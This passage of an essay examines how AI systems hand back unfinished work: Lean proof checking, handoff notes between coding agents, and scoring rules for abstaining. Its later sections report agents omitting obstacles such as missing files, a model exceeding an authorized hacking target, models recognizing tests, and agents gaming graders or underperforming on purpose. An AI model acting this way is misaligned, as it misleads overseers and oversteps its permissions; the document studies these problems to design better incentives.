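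AI systems often write the formal statement as well as the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how researchers give AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language, which it translates into Lean before trying to solve it. Somebody then has to compare the translation with the original.

The proof may differ from the written version too. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem as stated in Lean, but a mathematician who wants to build on a step of the written argument can't assume that Lean has checked it. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer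 can solve. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

Partial work from an AI also needs a stricter check than a colleague's. Lean's manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the user, and recommends checking both with a program called Comparator. The user names the theorem that the proof must establish and the axioms it may use. The example on Comparator's Reservoir page permits three axioms. They don't include `sorryAx`, which Lean uses in place of a missing proof, so a proof with a hidden gap would fail. A system that returns a partial proof could run this check on each lemma it presents as finished.

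The kernel can contain mistakes. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents are very effective at finding its vulnerabilities, and links to two reports on such bugs from August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and users can recheck a proof with all of them. One has a formal proof of its own consistency and can check all of mathlib in about 100 seconds. With several independent checkers, a kernel bug is now much less likely to cause trouble than a statement nobody has read properly.

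### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems, so the published results cover roughly one in eleven. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says each result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The announcement mentions ten summaries of the model's reasoning and statistics on the number of problems attempted, but no notes on why the other attempts failed. Such notes might have kept mathematicians from repeating failed approaches.

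About 45% of the papers in the October release came with Lean code. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* describes an earlier release that included a Lean certificate for each of its ten results. In the October release, Lean had not always checked the main result of a paper that came with code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and estimates that for about 38 of them (13%), the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard has the impression that the company published before some of the formal proofs were complete.

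For example, one paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code does not cover the full conjecture. The code's headline theorem is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Xena calls an impressive achievement in itself but not the main result. A reader has to compare the code with the paper to discover this. OpenAI could have stated the conjecture in Lean, connected it to the corollary and marked every missing step with "sorry". Lean would then have listed what remained to be checked, and anyone could have worked on any part of it.

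The risk in the unchecked papers became clear within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI withdrew them with notices explaining the gap and, according to Retraction Watch, revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or clarify which results it depended on. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that more errors probably remained. A Lean proof of the main theorem would have exposed the sign error if the proof had included the faulty step, and a map of dependencies would have automatically identified the two papers that relied on the construction.

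Before relying on the Lean code, mathematicians needed to confirm that it stated the right theorem and that it compiled. Compiling can be difficult in practice. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to give him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. By mid-November, nobody had systematically run these checks on many of the October papers, although Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

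Mathematicians also want to understand a proof, which takes longer than confirming it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified by Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority until one has studied the proof. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics, but warn that doing it badly would waste resources and make lasting damage more likely.

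In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) go further and call the release industrial pollution. They argue that a theorem becomes shared knowledge only after people have read, criticized and absorbed it, and that human attention is too scarce for hundreds of dense papers at once. If a specialist needed a week to understand each manuscript, the whole set would take one person about 14 years. Lean can remove much of the checking time from that total, but little of the time people need to understand the work.

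The objection is strongest when nobody asked for the work. A mathematician stuck on one lemma already knows what it should say, why it matters and where it fits, so a proof of it, or a smaller remaining gap, takes little extra effort to understand. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes a use much closer to this, in which mathematicians use AI to help verify their own papers. They wrote the theorems, so they are well placed to notice when the Lean version proves something else.

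## Returning unfinished code and the knowledge behind it

An unfinished Lean proof shows which parts Lean has checked and which are missing. When a programmer opens a coding agent's unfinished work, they can see every line the agent changed, but usually not why it changed them, what it tried first or which tests it ran.

Suppose a calendar program shows all-day events a day early to users in New York. The program stores an event on 5 March as midnight in Greenwich, when it is still 7 p.m. on 4 March in New York. A coding agent works on the bug and stops with eleven of twelve tests passing. The programmer who takes over tries what looks like a simple fix, storing noon instead of midnight. This corrects the date in New York, but noon in Greenwich is already 1 a.m. the next day in Auckland, so users there now see events a day late. The agent had tried the same fix and dropped it, but left no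 record of the attempt in the files.

The programmer loses this time finding out what the predecessor already knew. In the break-even condition, it adds to the time spent understanding and checking the code, so it can cancel out the time saved by starting from code that is mostly right.

### Interrupting one agent and starting another

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured this by stopping one coding agent partway through a task and having another continue. They used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source projects with tests that check whether a fix works. Each task should take a person between 15 minutes and four hours.

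An agent running on the open-weight model Qwen began each task, and the researchers froze the project's files at up to three points:

- after the agent's first change to the source code (75 cases)
- after the first test result that followed a change (75 cases)
- after the first change the agent made following a failed test (31 cases)

This gave 181 interruption points. At each one, successors took over with identical files and either nothing else, a raw trace (the full log of commands, outputs and edits), a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed fields. Qwen, Gemma and Devstral each served as the successor in all four conditions, which made 2,172 takeovers.

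In the results, a step is one action by the model or one response from its tools, and tokens are the word fragments in which models read text:

| Successor | View of earlier work | Median steps | Median tokens read | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Files only | 99 | 1.63 million | 46.4% |
| | Raw trace | 41 | 0.81 million | 52.5% |
| | Summary | 53 | 0.60 million | 51.4% |
| | Structured note | 55 | 0.66 million | 50.8% |
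| Gemma | Files only | 49 | 0.74 million | 42.5% |
| | Raw trace | 21 | 0.30 million | 49.2% |
| | Summary | 33 | 0.32 million | 44.2% |
| | Structured note | 39 | 0.32 million | 43.6% |
| Devstral | Files only | 175 | 3.94 million | 34.3% |
| | Raw trace | 73 | 1.66 million | 49.2% |
| | Summary | 123 | 2.30 million | 43.6% |
| | Structured note | 125 | 2.30 million | 44.8% |

The trace cut steps by 57 to 59%, and the summaries and structured notes cut them by 20 to 46%. Each of the three reduced the tokens read by 42 to 63%. Successors that had only the files used the extra steps and tokens to inspect changed code and rerun tests. The reductions also appeared when Gemma or Devstral had started the task instead of Qwen. They don't account for the work of writing the notes, which a model did before each takeover.

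The gains in tasks solved were smaller. The trace helped all three successors, but the summaries and structured notes clearly helped only Devstral. For Qwen and Gemma, the improvement from notes could be due to chance.

Some of the gain also came from tasks that were already solved. At 61 of the 181 points, the first agent had fixed the bug, and the successor only had to leave the fix intact. Devstral ended with a working fix in 77% of these cases when it had only the files, and in 98% when it had a summary. These cases account for 13 of the 17 additional tasks that Devstral solved with summaries. At the 110 points where the code was unfinished, the best view raised Devstral's success rate from 14% to 25% and Qwen's from 24% to 28%. A note can therefore keep a successor from breaking a working fix, but most of the unfinished tasks in this study stayed unfinished with any kind of note.

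Takeover was hardest after a failed test. Working from the files alone, Qwen needed a median of 122 steps at this point, compared with 101 after the first edit and 93 after the first test result. Devstral solved six of the 31 cases from the files alone and twelve with the trace. The files contain the agent's response to a failure but don't show what failed, so the successor can't tell whether the latest change is a considered repair or a guess. Part of the difficulty probably comes from the tasks themselves, because an agent reaches this point only after something has gone wrong. An AI usually hands work back to a human in the same situation, but after more failures.

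### Long traces and short notes

The trace saved the most steps but was much longer than either kind of note. The successor's first prompt had a median length of 87,000 characters with a trace, about 10,000 with either kind of note and 7,200 with neither, so the trace added about 80,000 characters and a note about 2,800. At six characters a word and 240 words a minute, a person would need about 55 minutes to read the trace and two minutes for the note.

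Shorter notes can leave out details that the successor needs. KC and Budathoki report that Qwen solved one bug in Sphinx, a program for writing documentation, only with the trace. It solved another Sphinx bug only with the structured note, which identified the cause, the relevant test and what was uncertain about the first agent's partial fix. In a third case, the structured note left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and Qwen failed with that note but succeeded with either the summary or the trace. A sensible compromise is to give the successor a short note with links to the relevant parts of the trace.

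The study's main limitation is that only models took over the unfinished work. A model can read a long log in seconds, whereas a person may already know the code or have a colleague who wrote it and can explain it, so the steps saved can't be converted into minutes of a programmer's time. The reading times suggest that people would prefer the notes to the trace even more strongly than the token counts imply.

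### What people do with agents' code

Records from open-source projects show how often people take over code from agents. Agents usually submit their work as pull requests, which are sets of changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 accepted pull requests and found that reviewers had added their own changes to 28 (7.7%). Maintainers accepted 288 of the 364 (79.1%) without adding changes or going back and forth with the agent.

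People discard more code when they work directly with an agent. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that 59.4% of the code agents produced ended up in the users' saved work. The agent rewrote the rest or the user discarded it.

People also work on agents' code after accepting it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that 4.5% of accepted agent pull requests had a confirmed fix within 30 days. The same agent submitted 69.6% of those fixes and people submitted 27.4%. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) counted all later changes to agents' code, not only fixes, and found that people made 87.7% of them. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026) found that when people refer to an agent's pull request in another one, they mostly do so to build on it.

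Most of these studies begin with work that someone had accepted. None of them compares a developer who resumes an agent's abandoned work with one who starts from scratch, so they don't show how much effort people spend rediscovering what the agent had learned.

### Requirements that weaken in a summary

In the calendar example, the agent has also written a script to correct events already saved in the live database. The database administrator requires a tested backup before anyone runs it. If the agent writes "a backup would be advisable" in its summary, the next reader won't learn that they have to wait for one.

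*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens when one agent passes a task to another. Its 1,296 trials used invented office tasks, such as sending a document that still lacked security approval. In each trial, a model with all the facts correctly identified the missing approval. A model then wrote a handoff under various conditions, and a separate agent read the handoff, but not the full policy, and chose what to do.

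| How the requirement reached the next agent | Requirement weakened or lost | Agent chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened, keeping a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Surrounded by repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left for the next agent to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarized several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |

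Repeated summarizing damaged the most handoffs, but leaving the next agent to settle the approval led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions. A sentence such as "please confirm the approval if needed" presents a required check as something the reader can choose to skip.

The researchers repaired the damaged handoffs by restoring four facts: that the reader must stop, what has to happen first, who can approve it, and what the reader may do in the meantime. In a test on 64 handoffs, each run twice, restoring all four reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. The instruction to stop mattered most. Agents still took the forbidden action 7% of the time when only that instruction was missing, but never when only one of the other three facts was missing.

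The forbidden-action rates would probably be lower in many workplaces. Sun and colleagues told the acting agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it, and several of their conditions deliberately put pressure on the requirement. Telling the agent to check for authorization reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. But the handoff was still misleading, so anyone who read it later without that instruction would face the same risk.

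KC and Budathoki instead told their successors to treat notes as historical evidence and verify important claims against the files. That is good advice for a statement such as "the display code is correct", which a successor can test, but it would be dangerous for "do not run the script", because a successor can't tell from the code whether the administrator has a reason for the rule. A note should therefore separate claims, which the reader should check, from prohibitions, which the reader should follow until the named person lifts them.

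### A handoff note for the calendar bug

Combining the two studies gives a note like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | All-day events must appear on the date the user entered, in every time zone. The original bug report takes precedence over this note. |
| Changes | `dates.py` now stores all-day events as plain dates, without a time. `display.py` shows those dates without converting them. `repair_events.py` is a new script for correcting events that users have already saved. |
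| Evidence | Last command: `pytest tests/test_all_day.py`. Eleven tests pass. `test_weekly_repeat` fails: it expects 12 March and gets 11 March. Not tested: export to other calendar programs. |
| Failed attempts | Storing noon instead of midnight. This fixed New York but showed events a day late in Auckland. |
| Open questions | Does `repeat.py` still use the old conversion? This would explain the failed test, but it is a guess. Check this first. |
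| Prohibitions | STOP: do not run `repair_events.py` on the live database. Required first: a tested backup. Who can approve: the database administrator. Until then: use the test copy. |
| How to undo | All changes are on the branch `all-day-fix`, a separate line of work. Deleting it leaves the main program as it was. The script has not run, so all saved events are unchanged. |

Software can fill in part of this note without relying on the agent's account. KC and Budathoki took the changed files, the last test command and its result directly from the logs, then had a model write the rest. This way, the most checkable facts are recorded even if the model omits obstacles from its report. The model still has to explain why the noon approach failed, because a log contains only the commands and their results.

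KC and Budathoki's format had fields for uncertainty and for undoing changes, but none for prohibitions. The entry above uses Sun and colleagues' four facts. If another agent takes over and later writes its own note, software should copy this entry word for word, because each new summary could weaken it. A shared record can also help. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a format that stores handoffs, approvals and people's edits as separate entries in a permanent log.

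The programmer may misread even a complete note. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, looked at the documentation of three customer-service and sales products that pass conversations from an AI to an employee. The products supply the conversation history or a summary, but the documentation describes no test of whether the employee understood it. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking the recipient to explain the scope of the work, apply what they have learned and identify open questions. For the calendar bug, the AI could ask the programmer what would happen in Auckland if the program stored noon. Answering would take a few seconds and show whether the programmer understood the cause of the bug. Zhu and colleagues have not tested the method, and they note that a correct answer doesn't prove full understanding.

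### Whether taking over saves time

The best-known evidence on AI and programming speed comes from a 2025 trial by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

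Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of review and cleanup. Without those 11 minutes, the task would still have taken 108, so this work alone does not explain the slowdown. Developers also spent time writing prompts and waiting for answers, and their screens were idle more often.

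An average can hide large differences between tasks. Because each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo reanalysed the data and calculated that AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, had more favourable results. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for ten developers from the first trial (95% confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take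 two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR concluded that AI probably did speed up developers by early 2026, but could not say by how much. The 19% slowdown in the first trial therefore applies to early 2025 and shouldn't guide decisions about current agents.

Both trials measured AI assistance in general. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, is more relevant to finishing an agent's work. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from the same kind of projects, and researchers examined 15 of the results. None was ready to use. Eleven failed the project's tests, and the four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own. METR (2026) later had four maintainers review 296 AI-written fixes and again found that many fixes that pass automatic tests would not be accepted.

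The researchers estimated that repairing one of the 15 results would take 42 minutes on average, compared with the 78 minutes maintainers needed to do a task themselves. The estimate was 26 minutes for the four that passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the other 11. Even the failed attempts therefore seemed worth repairing. But these were rough guesses by researchers who could compare the agent's code with a finished human solution. A developer who takes over a real task has no such solution and must first find out what is wrong.

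That leaves 36 minutes (78 minus 42) for understanding and checking. The two-minute note fits easily, but reading the whole 55-minute trace would take longer than the time saved.

### When to discard the branch

A developer often can't tell at first whether an agent's branch is worth repairing. Suppose they spend *u* minutes understanding and checking it. With probability *g*, the branch turns out to be good enough to repair, which takes *r* minutes. Otherwise they discard it and start afresh, which takes *s* minutes. Looking at the branch saves time on average if

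*u* + *g* × *r* + (1 − *g*) × *s* < *s*

which simplifies to

*u* < *g* × (*s* − *r*)

With METR's estimates and an even chance that the branch is usable, the right-hand side is 0.5 × (78 − 42), or 18 minutes. A developer who expects to need longer than that just to understand the branch should start from scratch. For a bug that would take 20 minutes to fix from scratch and 15 to fix by repairing the branch, the limit is two and a half minutes.

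The limit is lower for people who know the code well, because they can start over quickly. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down more on tasks they were more familiar with. A newcomer may gain more from the same branch but is less able to judge it.

A branch is rarely worth repairing if the agent misunderstood the problem. Suppose the agent assumed that the calendar's fault was in the display code and added a day for American users in nine places. If the real cause is how the program stores dates, a programmer would have to find and remove all nine corrections before fixing it. Running the same agent again may not help, since *Confident and Wrong* found that agents tend to misread a problem the same way each time. Discarding the branch also makes sense if it changes many files and there is no record of what the agent tested, or if someone else has already fixed the bug. Research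 reviewed by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that an earlier fix was one of the most common reasons maintainers did not accept an agent's pull request.

Rejection alone is a poor reason to throw code away. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent.

The handoff note may be useful even when the code is worthless. A programmer who deletes the branch `all-day-fix` and starts from a clean copy still benefits from knowing that storing noon fails in Auckland, and still must not touch the live database without a backup. Systems should therefore store the note outside the branch, so that deleting the code doesn't delete the note.

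## Training a system to stop and say what is unfinished

In its handoff note for the calendar bug, the agent reported that one test fails and that it never tested exports. It could just as easily have reported that it had fixed the bug. The third premise, that a system truthfully reports what is unfinished, depends largely on how its developers score unfinished work during training.

### Why guessing pays

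Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary models graded this way. Model A either answers correctly or replies "I don't know". Model B gives the same correct answers but guesses wherever Model A would reply "I don't know".

Suppose two models each get 100 questions and know the answers to 70. Model A says it doesn't know the other 30, while Model B guesses. If one guess in five is right, Model A scores 70 and Model B scores 76, with 24 wrong answers. A developer who picks the higher score will release Model B, and training that rewards the score will gradually teach Model A to guess too. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students who write "September 30" in an exam when they know only that an event happened in autumn.

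Some wrong answers begin earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. A model can learn facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, only by memorizing them. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. These mistakes are not inevitable, because a model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid them. Later training could teach the model to admit such gaps, but most grading discourages this.

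The problem is worst for unusual subjects. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist and reports that they respond to these much as they do to rare ones. It also reports that models invent more about a concept the less often it appears in their training text. This is a problem for handbacks because the cases a system should return are often unusual.

Human ratings can add to the incentive. Many developers train models on people's judgements of which answer is better, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A model can then get a higher reward for making up a plausible answer than for admitting it doesn't have one. Using another language model as the grader makes this worse.

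Asking a model to abstain may not be enough. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### A score for handing back

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and a handback earns *h*. If the system's answer has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns on average

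*p* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

This is more than *h* when

*p* > (*h* + *c*) / (1 + *c*)

Ordinary grading doesn't penalize wrong answers (*c* = 0) or reward handbacks (*h* = 0), so the threshold is zero and every guess is worth making. If a wrong answer loses one point (*c* = 1) and a handback still earns nothing, the system should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a handback earns 0.3 points, the threshold rises to 65%, because answering means giving up a guaranteed 0.3 points. This is Chow's rule with *d* = (1 − *h*) / (1 + *c*).

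Applied to the 1,000 cases of the running example, the rule gives:

| Loss for a wrong answer (*c*) | Reward for a handback (*h*) | Threshold for answering | Returned cases | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 45 |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 40 | 21 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 65% | 40 | 21 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 90% | 100 | 9 |
| 9 | 0 | 90% | 100 | 9 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 99% | 400 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 100% | 1,000 | 0 |

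Raising the threshold from 50% to 65% changes nothing here, because the system has no cases in that range. To make it return the 60 cases it is 80% likely to get right, a developer has to raise the penalty, the reward or both.

The system doesn't have to calculate *p* for this to work. With *c* = 9 and *h* = 0, answering one of those 60 cases earns 1 point four times in five and loses 9 points once in five, an average loss of 1 point. Training will make the system answer such cases less and less often, as long as it can tell them apart from the easy ones.

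If the system can't tell which cases it has solved, the rule leads it to return either every case or none. With *c* = 1, GPT-5.2-Codex would have earned the most in Kaddour and colleagues' test by returning every case, including the 35% that it had solved. Hathidara's method of rewarding accurate predictions of success could help, because it improves the system's estimate of whether it has solved a case. The rule then determines what the system does with that estimate.

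A developer could also state *c* and *h* in the instructions and vary them during training. The same model could then learn to be more cautious about prescriptions than about lunches.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests their factual knowledge in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which applies the same rule with *c* = 1 and *h* = 0. Correct answers raise a model's net score, wrong answers lower it and refusals leave it unchanged. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. At the time, all but three models were more likely to make up an answer than to give a correct one, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

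The company also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Of the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly, this is the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. It is therefore a measure of how often the model guesses when it doesn't know:

| Model | Version of the test | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Original | 50% |
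| Claude Opus 4.7 | Original | 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Original | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 1.1 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | 1.1 | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 1.1 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 1.1 | 4% |

GPT-5.5 resembles Kalai and colleagues' Model B. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that it answered 57% of the test's questions correctly, the highest accuracy of any model, but got about 37% wrong and declined to answer only 6%.

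Developers can make a model guess less without teaching it much more. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra lowered OpenAI's guessing rate from 92% to 51%, with only a modest increase in accuracy. The rates for GPT-6.2, reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), are slightly higher, but version 1.1 of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The two Gemini 4 models show that a leading model can decline to answer nearly every time it doesn't know.

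A low guessing rate doesn't make a model useful. The small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, and a model that refused every question would have the best possible rate, zero. A good model can also have a high rate. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79% of questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. Its guessing rate is therefore about 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's, but a user would see far fewer wrong answers from it than from GPT-5.5.

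Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the main benchmarks score uncertainty, because a few separate tests of guessing can't outweigh the many benchmarks that reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has partly done this by including a test that measures guessing in its overall index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on that test a weight of 10% and a low guessing rate a weight of 5%.

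These weights can go too far and reward a model for withholding a correct answer. Suppose a model gets 79 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines nine. If it instead answers one of those nine correctly, its accuracy rises by one point, which adds 0.10 to its index score. But its guessing rate also rises, from 57% (12 out of 21) to 60% (12 out of 20), which subtracts 0.14.

### How a system learns to give up

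A reward for handbacks can have the same effect during training. Suppose another hour of work gives an agent a chance *q* of finishing a case, but costs *k* points because the developer wants to save computing time. If the agent can tell at the end of the hour that it has failed, it can still hand the case back. Continuing therefore earns on average *q* + (1 − *q*) × *h* − *k*, while stopping now earns *h*. Continuing pays only if

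*q* > *k* / (1 − *h*)

With *k* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.3, the agent should continue if it has more than a 14% chance of finishing. If a handback earns 0.8, it should continue only if the chance is above 50%. At 0.9, continuing would be no better than stopping even if the agent were certain to finish, so it might as well stop at once.

Lowering *h* helps, but any fixed reward pays as much for an untouched file labelled "unfinished" as for eleven passing tests and a clear note. An agent that doesn't expect to finish a case then has no reason to do any work on it. The reward should instead depend on how useful the returned work is. One measure is the share of the recipient's time that it saves:

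*h* = (*s* − *u* − *r*) / *s*

As before, *s*, *u* and *r* are the times needed to start from scratch, to understand and check the work, and to repair it. With METR's estimates for *s* and *r* (78 and 42 minutes) and ten minutes for *u*, *h* is 0.33. An untouched file gets a reward of about zero. The Lean sketch that relied on a false lemma would get a negative reward, because a mathematician could lose a week working on it.

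The scorer also has to recognize a handback. Shahid and colleagues require their protocol to treat an explicit decision to abstain as distinct from silence, a timeout, a failure or a low-confidence answer. If the log records both a careful handback and a crash as "no result", a developer can't reward the handback without also rewarding the crash.

### Paying for the recipient's success

Developers can't time a person on every training run, so they need a measure of usefulness that takes less work. Counting passed tests or proved lemmas is easy, but an agent can raise the count by writing easy tests and trivial lemmas. The final result is harder to fake, so a developer could have someone else finish the case and reward the agent based on how well that person does.

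The reward has to subtract what the recipient would have achieved without the agent's work. Suppose people solve 95% of easy cases unaided. An agent that earned 0.95 points for passing on an easy case would have little reason to solve any itself. If it earned only the improvement in the recipient's chance of success, passing on an untouched case would earn nothing.

A developer could measure this improvement as KC and Budathoki did, by running successors with and without a record of the earlier work. But the results would be noisy, so an agent would need many pairs of runs to learn which notes help. Even with a gain as large as Devstral's on unfinished cases, where the success rate rose from 14% to 25%, about two pairs in three would end the same way with and without the record if the results were independent. In about one in ten, the successor would succeed only without it.

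An agent rewarded for helping models that act as recipients might also learn to return its whole raw trace, which suits a model but would take a person most of an hour to read. The developer could discourage this by penalizing the agent for reading time, as long as the penalty is based on a person's reading time rather than a model's.

If a system is trained on the approval of the people who receive its handoff notes, a confident note that discourages checking can score higher than an honest one that leads to an hour of extra work. Automatic graders have a similar weakness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judges GPT-6.2 Astra to be very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. Later outcomes, such as whether anyone has to fix the code within 30 days, are harder to manipulate but arrive too late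 to guide most training.

An agent could also leave a trivial last step undone. This is always its safest choice if it earns nearly as much when the recipient succeeds as when it succeeds itself, and only finished answers can lose *c* points. Coverage would then fall to zero and people would have to open every case, even though the agent was doing nearly all the work. A system that deliberately underperforms could also exploit any of these rewards.

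### Obstacles that agents leave out

In the scoring rule, *p* is the chance that an answer is right, but in practice an agent's reward depends on whether the grader accepts the answer. Suppose an agent can't find a file it needs, invents the figures, and reports the job as done. It earns 1 point if the grader doesn't notice and loses *c* points if the grader does. By the same arithmetic, hiding the missing file gives a higher expected reward than reporting it if the chance of going unnoticed is greater than (*h* + *c*) / (1 + *c*).

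With *c* = 1 and *h* = 0.3, honesty is the better choice only if the grader catches more than 35% of such reports. With *c* = 9, the threshold falls to 7%. Developers who can't make their graders much better at catching these reports can raise the penalty instead, though the agent will also hand back more of the cases it is unsure about.

Agents that meet an obstacle can go beyond what they are permitted to do, which is worse than hiding the obstacle. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether models do this when a hacking task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but an agent that stops where it should may still write a misleading report.

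OpenAI's next models were worse at reporting what had blocked their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that in two tests, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". On most other alignment tests, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is not reassured by this, because GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. If it behaves better when it recognizes a test, omissions could be more common in real work.

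OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. Instructions probably work better here than they did for the birthday question because the information is available to the agent. An agent that fails to open a file has an error message in its log, whereas DeepSeek-V3 had no comparable record of what it didn't know. Developers who use the models outside Codex would have to add similar instructions themselves.

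The omissions may be part of a wider tendency to leave things out. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about code, because it more often omitted key facts. OpenAI says the new models use fewer tokens, and shorter answers might leave less room to mention obstacles.

In long sessions, an agent may lose the information it needs to report what is unfinished. Agents periodically summarize their earlier work to make room for more, and OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can lose details about why a fix failed. In Codex, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes and search earlier parts of the session. This makes an honest report possible but doesn't ensure that the agent writes one.

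Partial credit alone doesn't encourage honesty either. According to Artificial Analysis, AutomationBench-AA, a test of office tasks, scores the share of objectives an agent completes without breaking certain rules. Under such a score, an agent that completes seven of ten objectives gets the same credit whether it lists the other three as unfinished or claims to have completed all ten.

To train an agent to report honestly, a developer can score its report separately from its work. For example, they might delete a file that the task requires, then check whether the report mentions that the file is missing. Because the developer created the obstacle, the grader knows what to look for. But if the agent learns to recognize planted obstacles, it may report those and still omit real ones, so the developer should also compare reports with logs from ordinary work.

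### When to stop and ask

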